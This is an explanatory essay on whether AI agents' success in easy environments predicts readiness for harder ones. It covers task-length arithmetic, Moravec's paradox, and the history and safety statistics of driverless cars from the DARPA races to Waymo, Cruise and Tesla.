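# Whether AI success in easy environments predicts readiness for hard ones

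## What an environment ladder is and what it is supposed to predict

An environment ladder is a set of settings, called rungs, ordered from easy to hard. People treat success on one rung as a step towards success on the next. A company building a driverless car might start on an empty test track, move to a quiet suburb, and end in a dense city. Developers of AI agents (AI models that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line) have a similar ladder. A puzzle with a known answer is near the bottom, followed by a self-contained coding task, which an agent can finish without consulting anyone, and then a live codebase, where colleagues are also changing the program.

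Engineers have good reasons for climbing ladders that are unrelated to forecasting, most obviously that mistakes on a test track do little damage. *Designing Agents*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, describes two broad research strategies: start in simple environments and make them more complex, or put simple agents into natural environments and add reasoning later. Designers can sometimes prove that a system will behave well in a simple environment, but the system will be specialised. For example, a robot that paints car parts perfectly won't detect that somebody has put a different part in front of it.

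Forecasting is a more demanding use of the ladder. A forecaster sees a system do well on the track and then in the suburb, and infers how it will do in the city and perhaps when it will be ready. How reliable that inference is depends on what makes the higher rungs harder.

### The parts of difficulty

Difficulty has several parts, and they don't always rise together. The table compares the two ends of the software ladder on seven of them.

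| Part of difficulty | Puzzle with a known answer | Live codebase with colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many situations can arise | Only those the rules allow | No fixed limit |
| How much is hidden | Nothing | Past decisions, unwritten conventions, other people's plans |
| Whether others react | No | Colleagues edit, review and object |
| How long the chain of steps is | Usually short | Often hundreds of steps over days |
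| What an error costs | A wrong answer | Possibly an outage or lost data |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Yes, by starting again | Often, but not always after release |
| How soon anyone can check success | At once | Partly at once, partly months later |

Several of these have standard names in computer science. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, sort environments by features such as whether the agent can see everything relevant, whether other agents are present, whether one decision affects later ones, and whether the world changes while the agent deliberates. Their main example is an automated taxi. It can't see what other drivers are thinking, its tyres can burst, and the traffic keeps moving while the software decides what to do. Chess also has an opponent and a long chain of moves, but the whole board is visible and every move has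 one definite result.

A physical environment can be simpler than a software one. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in the real world, but the lighting never varies and the robot has only two actions to choose from. Russell and Norvig judge the Internet to be about as complex as the physical world, so a ladder made entirely of software can include very complex environments.

Hidden information alone can make a task take much longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) compared how quickly maintainers and skilled outside contractors fixed the same problems in a codebase belonging to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Both had the same code and the same request, and the maintainer's existing knowledge is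 the likeliest explanation for most of the gap.

METR's own test tasks sit low on several rows of the table because a program scores each one, no other agent interferes, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as a scarce resource or real-time coordination. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. No task in the suite had more than 8 of the features, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15, so the top of this ladder is outside the range they measured.

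### Three claims that ladders invite

The *order claim* is that systems master the rungs in the order people rank them. A system that succeeds on a higher rung while failing a lower one is evidence against the claim. People have to fix the ranking before the results come in, because if they label as "hard" whatever machines still fail at, the order claim will always hold.

I expect success on one rung to best predict readiness for the next when each rung includes most of the one below, as city driving includes most of what happens in a suburb and adds to it. The prediction is less reliable when the rungs differ in kind. One setting may provide less information while errors have worse consequences in another, and there is no agreed way to weigh these difficulties against each other.

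The *timing claim* is that progress on lower rungs predicts when a higher one will be reached. It counts against the claim if higher rungs are repeatedly reached earlier or later than predicted. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called one version of this mistake the "first-step fallacy", the belief that any improvement, however small, moves the field along a single line that ends in general intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Melanie Mitchell, 2021) repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who likened this to crediting a monkey that climbs a tree with progress towards the moon. Other evidence is more favorable to the claim. Kwa and colleagues found that between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points among both messier and tidier tasks, although agents did worse on the messier ones.

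The *readiness claim* is that success on the hardest available test shows a system is fit for real use without close supervision. Systems that pass the test but often need people to step in during ordinary work are evidence against the claim. Even the hardest available test may be much easier than the job, in which case passing it would be weak evidence of readiness.

One claim about a ladder can hold while another fails. Driverless cars moved up the rungs in roughly the expected order, but years later than many developers had promised. A forecaster could predict exactly when systems will reach a test score and still be wrong about what the score means for users. A realistic enough trial of the job itself would be good evidence of readiness even if systems had skipped half the rungs below it.

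### Moravec's paradox

The order claim needs a ranking, and the most natural one, how hard people find each task, is a poor guide. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed what is now called Moravec's paradox, that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, yet engineers struggled or failed to make machines see and move as well as a one-year-old. For a chess-playing robot, picking up a piece is harder than choosing a move that beats a grandmaster. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

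Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had far longer to refine sight and movement than abstract reasoning, so people see and move superbly without noticing the effort. Erdil adds that intuition goes wrong because people judge a task's difficulty by how much the best performers outdo everyone else. Chess ability varies enormously and walking ability doesn't, so chess feels harder, but this variation is a poor guide to how much computation either one takes. The parts of difficulty explain some of the pattern more simply, because a board game has fixed rules and no hidden information, and a program can play itself millions of times and learn the result of each game immediately.

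In Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Among the remaining tasks, human difficulty and machine difficulty will be negatively related almost automatically. This is a good objection to the strong version of the paradox, which holds that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. It doesn't refute the weaker version, which holds only that human difficulty is an unreliable guide to machine difficulty, because a few clear counterexamples are enough to establish that.

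The machine ranking also changes when methods change. Vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning (training large neural networks on examples) produced a jump in object recognition around 2012 and 2013. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a forecast that missed this change. In a 2013 paper on which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best where a programmer could write rules for every contingency, which was true of much software at the time. Deep learning then succeeded at tasks for which nobody could write the rules. An order claim based on what is easy for current systems therefore depends on methods staying roughly the same.

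### The arithmetic of long tasks

Chain length is the part of difficulty whose effect is easiest to calculate. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any error ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is then *p*ⁿ. For 100 steps, that is about 37% when *p* = 0.99 and about 90% when *p* = 0.999. To finish 99% of the time, the system needs *p* of about 0.9999, or one error in 10,000 steps.

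In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the task length at which success falls to a chosen level *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For a 50% chance of success, this is about 69 steps at a per-step accuracy of 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. This matters for the timing claim because an improvement of less than one point, which looks like a plateau on a test of single steps, multiplies the feasible task length by ten.

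An agent that sometimes completes tasks of a given length may be ready to do only much shorter ones reliably. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) modeled METR's results by assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under that assumption, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks about one seventieth as long, which is under a minute.

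Real agents depart from these assumptions in at least two ways. The first is that they can recover from errors. An agent with *p* = 0.99 that catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes finishes the 100 steps about 90% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes. Kwa and colleagues saw early models keep repeating the same failed action, while models from GPT-4o onwards were better at trying something else. But recovery also depends on the environment. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it themselves without outside correction. A failing software test provides that correction, but the consequences of a bad design decision may not appear for months.

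Failures are also correlated, both within an attempt and between attempts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model answering without written reasoning had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. When the experimenters planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell further. Larger models had the same problem, but "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, largely avoided it.

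However, thinking models' step accuracy still depends on task length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments on two open reasoning models. In each, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the same opening steps. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer input that the longer task required.

The meaning of a success rate depends on how correlated the attempts are. If an agent succeeds 37% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has a 75% chance of at least one success in three attempts. If it instead always solves the same 37% of tasks and never solves the others, retrying doesn't help. METR's data fall between these cases. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

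This makes high reliability hard to estimate from ordinary test results. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate because a more flexible curve suggested that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Zhao points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same shape, so the curve can't establish this. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability, and Ord calls such estimates "deeply uncertain".

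### Assisting a person and acting alone

A system can be useful well before it is reliable if somebody checks its work. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, distinguishes environments in which an agent affects the outside world only through human intermediaries from those in which it acts directly. An agent is assisting if it drafts a code change for an engineer to approve, and acting alone if it releases the change without review, even though the model and the codebase are the same.

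The agent with *p* = 0.99 finishes 100 steps alone 37% of the time. Suppose a person inspects the work after every ten steps and sends back any block that contains an error. Each block succeeds about 90% of the time, so the ten blocks take about eleven attempts on average, and the agent finishes the task with roughly a tenth more work. This assumes that the person spots every error, that a failed block can be run again, and that errors don't repeat on the second try.

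Those assumptions hold much better for some jobs than for others. An engineer can spend an afternoon reviewing a code change and reject it without harm. Someone supervising a car in city traffic may have a second or two to react, and can't undo a collision. The assistant also saves effort only if its work is easier to check than to do.

A supervised success rate measures the combined performance of the person and the machine. If a safety driver takes the wheel once a day, the car's accident record leaves out any accidents those interventions prevented. Evidence for the readiness claim therefore has to include the number of interventions and an estimate of what would have happened without them. Rare failures also matter more without a driver. Software that mishandles a situation once in 100,000 miles is still nearly as useful to an attentive driver, but a car with nobody at the wheel needs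 a safe response to that situation.

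## Driverless cars from desert courses to city service

Driving is the longest-running and best-documented example in AI of progression from easy environments to harder ones. Engineers have publicly attempted successive stages since 2004, and most stages have a recorded date and result.

| Date | Setting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2004 | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | No vehicle finished; the best covered 7.4 miles |
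| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | Five vehicles finished |
| November 2007 | About 60 miles of mock city streets with traffic | Six of eleven vehicles finished |
| 2010 | Ten 100-mile routes on California roads, with a safety driver | Google's cars completed all ten without the driver taking over |
| October 2020 | Suburbs of Phoenix, nobody at the wheel | Waymo opened its service to anyone |
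| June 2024 | San Francisco, nobody at the wheel | Waymo opened its service to anyone |
| September 2026 | 15 US cities, nobody at the wheel | Waymo carried public riders in all of them |

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the first three events as races with cash prizes. The desert courses were rough but otherwise simple. Each team received a file of closely spaced GPS points marking the route, and officials paused vehicles to keep them apart. The software had to find a drivable path but never had to predict what another driver would do. Stanford's Stanley won the 2005 race in just under seven hours. It used lasers to identify drivable ground nearby, then searched its camera image for ground further ahead that looked similar.

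The 2007 race, held on a disused air force base in California, added other traffic. The cars had to merge, park and take turns at four-way stops among other robots and cars driven by people. Carnegie Mellon's car won, and the MIT and Cornell cars collided at low speed. The mock city had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and every human driver knew that some of the cars were driverless.

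In 2009, Google started the driverless car project that became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Google hired many engineers from these races for the project. Its founders chose ten test routes, including San Francisco's crooked Lombard Street, the Bay Area's bridges and the coast road towards Los Angeles. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, and the team could retry a route until the car completed it without help.

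Self-driving cars went from the failed desert race to 1,000 miles of varied public roads in less than seven years. Another ten years passed before a driverless service opened in some of the easiest suburbs in the country, with wide roads, little rain and few pedestrians. Those suburbs are much simpler to drive in than Lombard Street, and the service was a harder step only because nobody was in the car to take over.

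### Automation levels and the operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the usual vocabulary for this difference in 2014. Its scale has six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does everything else |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly and takes over without being asked |
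| 3 | Drives, within set limits | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives within set limits, and brings itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The "set limits" are a driving system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours it is designed for. Waymo's domain in a new city might be 50 square miles of mapped streets.

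The levels of driving automation describe who is responsible for what, though people often misread them as a scale of ability. A shuttle that drives around a campus at 10 mph with nobody aboard is at Level 4, while a car that can handle almost any road in the country is at Level 2 if its driver has to keep watching. No company has a Level 5 car.

A developer can therefore make progress in two ways, by widening the domain in which the car operates or by removing the human driver. Waymo removed the driver in a small domain and then widened it. Tesla sold a Level 2 system for use almost anywhere and is now trying to remove the driver. Progress in one is weak evidence about the other, since a supervising driver makes up for the system's rare failures.

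### Why freeways came late

Most people find freeways easier than city streets because everyone is going the same way, the lanes are wide and clearly marked, and there are no cyclists or traffic lights. Under the order claim, freeways would therefore come first.

Freeway driving did come first for cars with a person supervising. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon van steered itself for 98% of a 2,800-mile drive across the United States while researchers worked the pedals. By 2017 Tesla and General Motors were both selling cars that could steer and keep their distance on freeways. Google tested a similar feature with its employees in 2013 and dropped it after cameras showed them napping and putting on makeup at high speed.

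Waymo's driverless service in Phoenix opened on ordinary streets five years before it added freeway trips. Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) announced freeway trips that November for some public riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Speed is part of the explanation. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 65 mph needs nearly seven times the distance it needs at 25 mph, or roughly 200 feet instead of 30 on a dry road. The sensors therefore have to detect a stalled car or a fallen ladder from much farther away. Collision energy also grows with the square of speed, so an error that dents a bumper in town could kill someone on a freeway.

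Stopping is also less safe on a freeway. When a Waymo car in a city meets something it can't handle, it contacts a remote worker, who assesses the surroundings and advises it, sometimes by mapping a route around the obstacle (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The car can usually wait at the roadside for that advice. A car stopped in a freeway lane is a hazard, so the software has to solve more problems alone or keep driving until it reaches a shoulder or an exit.

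Difficult events are also rarer per mile on freeways, which makes freeway driving easy to demonstrate but slow to test. Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov called it "very easy to learn but very hard to master" without a human backup, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025). The company first spent more than a year carrying employees and their guests on freeways. It showed reporters video of its cars coping with flooding, animals in the road and other vehicles hydroplaning.

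Road construction was a harder case. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo paused freeway service in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo began restoring service at the end of July.

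On November 5, three driverless Waymos entered another construction zone. The next day, one tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said the recent construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. It continued testing with staff behind the wheel.

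Some of the delay probably doesn't count against the order claim, because companies may not release services in the order they master them. Taxi customers mostly want short city trips, and a cautious company would leave the fastest roads until last whatever its software could do. But the construction-zone problem looks like a gap in what the software can do, because it came back within about three months of the restart, even though Waymo had a recall and two months to fix it.

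A ranking of driving environments by difficulty has to account for supervision. With an attentive driver, freeways are easier than city streets because the software does the routine driving and the driver covers the rare cases. Without a driver, the software must also handle the rare cases, which are most of the difficulty. Forecasters who saw Level 2 cars drive on freeways in 2015 and inferred that driverless freeway travel was close were applying the ranking for supervised driving to driverless cars.

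### How many miles it takes to establish safety

A good demonstration is weak evidence of safety because it takes many miles to establish a low failure rate. Suppose a car fails at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is e^(−*rn*). If that chance is 5% or less, a clean run of *n* miles lets a tester reject the rate *r* with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *n* = −ln(0.05)/*r*, or about 3/*r*.

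Google's ten routes totaled 1,000 miles without an intervention. By this rule, they show only that interventions were rarer than about one every 333 miles, and even that bound favors the car, since the team could retry a failed route. By the benchmark Waymo uses, human drivers in the areas where it operates have a crash that injures someone about once every 265,000 miles. A car ten times as dangerous would still have about a 96% chance of driving 1,000 miles without injuring anyone.

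Deaths are rarer still. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, put the rate for American drivers at about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years.

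The human rate has changed only slightly since. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At those rates, the required failure-free distance would be between 214 and 273 million miles.

The 275 million miles is also a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety before release by test driving alone and would also need other methods.

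The problem is more manageable for injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test needs only about 4 million injury-free miles. A commercial fleet is also much larger than a hundred cars. In June 2026 Waymo reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles takes about 16 months. But the cars drive those miles while carrying the public, so the evidence comes too late to inform the decision to put them into service.

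The calculation also assumes that *r* stays the same. Developers regularly update their software and add new streets, so no single version is likely to drive 275 million miles in a fixed set of places. Waymo bases release decisions on a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It later checks that argument against crash statistics.

### The growth of Waymo's service

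In January 2025 Waymo had about 700 cars and gave more than 150,000 paid rides a week. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports 15 million rides that year, more than three times as many as the year before. By September 2026 the fleet had at least 3,800 cars, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026).

Through December 2025, Waymo had recorded 170.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its cars drove another 92 million miles in those four areas over the next six months, more than half the previous total.

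Counts of Waymo's cities differ slightly. Waymo counted 14 cities with public riders when Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened on September 1, 2026. Herger's text gives 13 metropolitan areas, although his table lists 14, and he notes that counting San José separately would make 15. Las Vegas opened two weeks later (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*), which makes 15 on Waymo's basis without counting San José separately. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) still gave 13 "operating areas" in November, apparently on a different basis.

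Opening the service to the public took much less time in later cities. The table shows the time between the first trips with nobody behind the wheel, usually carrying employees, and the day anyone could hail a car.

| City | First driverless trips | Open to anyone | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix suburbs | Autumn 2017 | October 2020 | About 3 years |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | June 2024 | About 27 months |
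| Dallas and Houston | Around the end of 2025 | August 2026 | About 8 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | Soon after July 8, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | About 3 months |

This is good evidence of transfer, meaning that much of what a system can do in one environment it can also do in another. A driving system that has learned to handle junctions and double-parked vans in San Francisco has learned most of what it needs to drive in San Diego. The evidence also supports a limited form of the timing claim, because someone who had watched the first few cities could have predicted that service would open faster in the next ones.

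The comparison exaggerates the speed-up. It leaves out the mapping and supervised testing that come before the first driverless trip. Waymo also picks which cities to enter, and the new service areas are small, about 50 square miles each in San Diego and Tampa, compared with more than 330 in the San Francisco area. Regulators and the pandemic also slowed the early launches for reasons unrelated to the software.

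Permits can still determine how soon service starts. Waymo planned to begin commercial service in London in September 2026, but Popa reported in the middle of that month that the company had no permit yet.

California publishes the most detailed figures. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier and the most in any month so far, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But July and August were weak, probably because of the freeway pause, and the third quarter had 3% fewer rides than the second.

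The cars drove 18% more miles that quarter, and most of the extra driving was empty. Of 33.3 million miles, 47.9% had no rider aboard, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been moving cars to prepare for new territory, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly distributed. The data can't show which explanation is right. Miles driven can therefore mislead forecasters as a measure of a deployment ramp, the growth in how widely people use a system and how little they supervise it.

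Remote workers helped the cars 161,824 times in the quarter, which is about 4 times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. That is more often than Google's cars needed help on their ten routes in 2010, but the help was of a different kind. Google's safety driver was there to prevent a crash. A remote worker mostly gives advice when the software can't determine how to proceed, and the software keeps control of the driving.

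Waymo's cars run without close supervision, in that nobody watches each one continuously, but they depend on human staff. The rate of remote help per mile was the same in both quarters. If that rate holds, the amount of remote help will grow in proportion to the miles driven.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in five metropolitan areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there with nobody in the driver's seat.

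| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The Waymo figures come from reports that federal rules require companies to file, and they include crashes that other drivers caused. The human figures come from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties. Waymo's researchers weight the human figures towards the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. They also raise the injury benchmark, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Even without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

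The most serious crashes are few, as one would expect from the RAND calculation. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, although the count could be missing a case or two because of missing police reports. There is much less evidence about deaths alone. Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but not without a death. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but a count that ignores fault has to include the death.

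The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark. Across the five areas, Waymo's injury-crash rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, though Waymo's rates in the two cities are fairly similar.

"Human drivers" here also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed part of this by comparing liability claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the driving population as a whole, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Newer vehicles therefore explain little of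 the difference. Nobody has a good estimate for sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive.

A less obvious problem is that driverless cars often crash with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from several driverless operators and found that 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Driverless crashes are less likely to injure someone than human drivers' crashes, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of that gap. The airbag comparison should be less affected, and it shows the same 82% reduction as the injury comparison.

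The results also vary by type of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often.

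Much of this evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and critics have asked for more independent work (Quartz, 2026). Jang cites an independent 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. The reduction is smaller than in Waymo's headline figures and applies to a category that includes milder crashes.

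The evidence that Waymo is safer than the average driver is strong for surface streets in these cities but doesn't extend far beyond them. The benchmarks exclude freeways, and the five areas get little snow, which Waymo's cars will encounter in Denver this winter. These statistics also wouldn't have revealed the construction-zone problem, because a car that drives past a crew without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count.

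### Cruise

In August 2023, California regulators allowed both Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors owned, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A ranking by difficulty of environment would have placed the two companies at the same level.

On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, as it was meant to do after a minor crash. The woman was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet.

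Pulling over after a minor crash is normally sensible, and that sort of safe stop defines Level 4. Here, pulling over caused further injury because the software had misclassified the crash. Most drivers would have known they had just hit someone and stayed where they were.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide within days. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

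One crash can't establish a crash rate, and Cruise's handling of regulators did at least as much damage as its driving. But other signs suggested that its cars were less ready than Waymo's. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Cruise staff intervened remotely every 2.5 to 5 miles. Waymo's rate in California in 2026 was once every 206 miles. The companies may have counted differently, but a gap that large is hard to explain that way. Both had the same permits and drove on the same streets, which suggests that a forecaster learns more from how much help a system needs at a given stage than from the fact that it reached that stage.

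### Tesla

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 in 10 to 12 cars, each with an employee monitoring the driving. It began offering rides without monitors to the public in January 2026, according to the Chinese news report *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026). By June the unsupervised service covered the whole Austin area, but with only about 20 cars. Tesla had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas at the time, and Waymo had 577.

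The size of a service area is therefore a poor guide to how much a fleet drives. Houston is another example. Tesla started there in April 2026 with about 25 square miles and expanded to downtown in October, when an independent tracker counted 34 driverless cars (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*).

The mileage has since grown quickly. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July 2026 and more than a million by September 3, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. On December 2 it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't say whether this includes miles with a monitor aboard. Kothari also cites a tracker's count of more than 1,300 vehicles, including Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Cybercabs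 were carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas, with Miami to follow on December 10.

Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million miles on public roads, so Tesla's start looks much faster. The comparison somewhat overstates Tesla's speed, because Waymo spent most of that decade on research rather than running a taxi service. But Tesla did start with software it had already developed on customers' cars across the country, and its service grew quickly once it removed the monitors.

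There is much less evidence about safety. Federal data list 17 crashes in Tesla's Austin fleet between July 2025 and April 2026, two of them with minor injuries. 刘 notes that all of these cars had a monitor on board, so the crash record reflects the car and the monitor together. The million unsupervised miles reported in September are too few to show much either. Human drivers in Austin would have about 0.2 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, according to Waymo's benchmarks, so most would also complete it without one.

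Over 10 million miles, the same human rate would produce about 33 injury crashes, enough for a reasonable comparison. To make it, researchers would need to know how many of those miles Tesla's cars drove without a monitor, and how many people were hurt during the unmonitored miles.

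## Forecasts about driverless cars and how they turned out

Many of the best-known forecasts about driverless cars date from 2015 to 2019, when the cars had done well in demonstrations but no company had opened a driverless service to the public. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a useful record of them. He published dated predictions on January 1, 2018 and has scored them every New Year's Day since, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). The table lists eight forecasts by Brooks and others, with the forecasters' own words in quotation marks.

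| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paul Christiano, April 2016 | 60% chance of self-driving ride service in 10 US cities | July 2023 | Missed; only Phoenix clearly counted |
| Ford, August 2016 | "fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing in 2021" | 2021 | Missed; Ford stopped funding its partner Argo AI in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous cars "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | 2021 | Missed by a wide margin |
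| Brooks, January 2018 | Driverless taxis "in 10 major US cities" | No earlier than 2025 | Held; Waymo's tenth area opened in February 2026 |
| Brooks, January 2018 | A driverless taxi service "with arbitrary pick and drop off locations" in one major city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo opened San Francisco to anyone in June 2024 |
| Chris Urmson of Aurora, March 2018 | "tens of thousands of vehicles" | 2020 or 2021 | Missed; Waymo had about 3,800 in September 2026 |
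| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019 | "one million robo-taxis" on the road | 2020 | Missed; there were none |
| Urmson, April 2019 | "small-scale deployments in the next five years", then a phase-in "over the next 30 to 50 years" | 2024, then 2049 to 2069 | First part met in October 2020; second part open |

Musk's promise was the furthest off. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) recalls that he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020. In December 2026, six years after the deadline, an independent tracker counted just over 1,300 Tesla robotaxis. Musk had missed earlier dates too. In a 2019 post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks cites Musk's predictions of "complete autonomy" and of a Tesla driving itself from Los Angeles to New York, both by 2017.

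Zimmer, Lyft's president, also expected private car ownership to nearly end in major US cities by 2025. Both of his forecasts appear in Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, which lists 44 failed forecasts, including six by Musk.

Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project before he co-founded Aurora, once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a license. He later said that he expected the first small services within five years and that the cars would take 30 to 50 years to spread. Waymo opened a small service to the public in Phoenix's suburbs 18 months after that forecast. People often quote only the "30 to 50 years", as though he had put driverless cars that far off. Yet a year before the forecast he had talked of tens of thousands of vehicles by 2020 or 2021, so people on either side can find a quotation from him that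 supports their view.

### Brooks's scorecard

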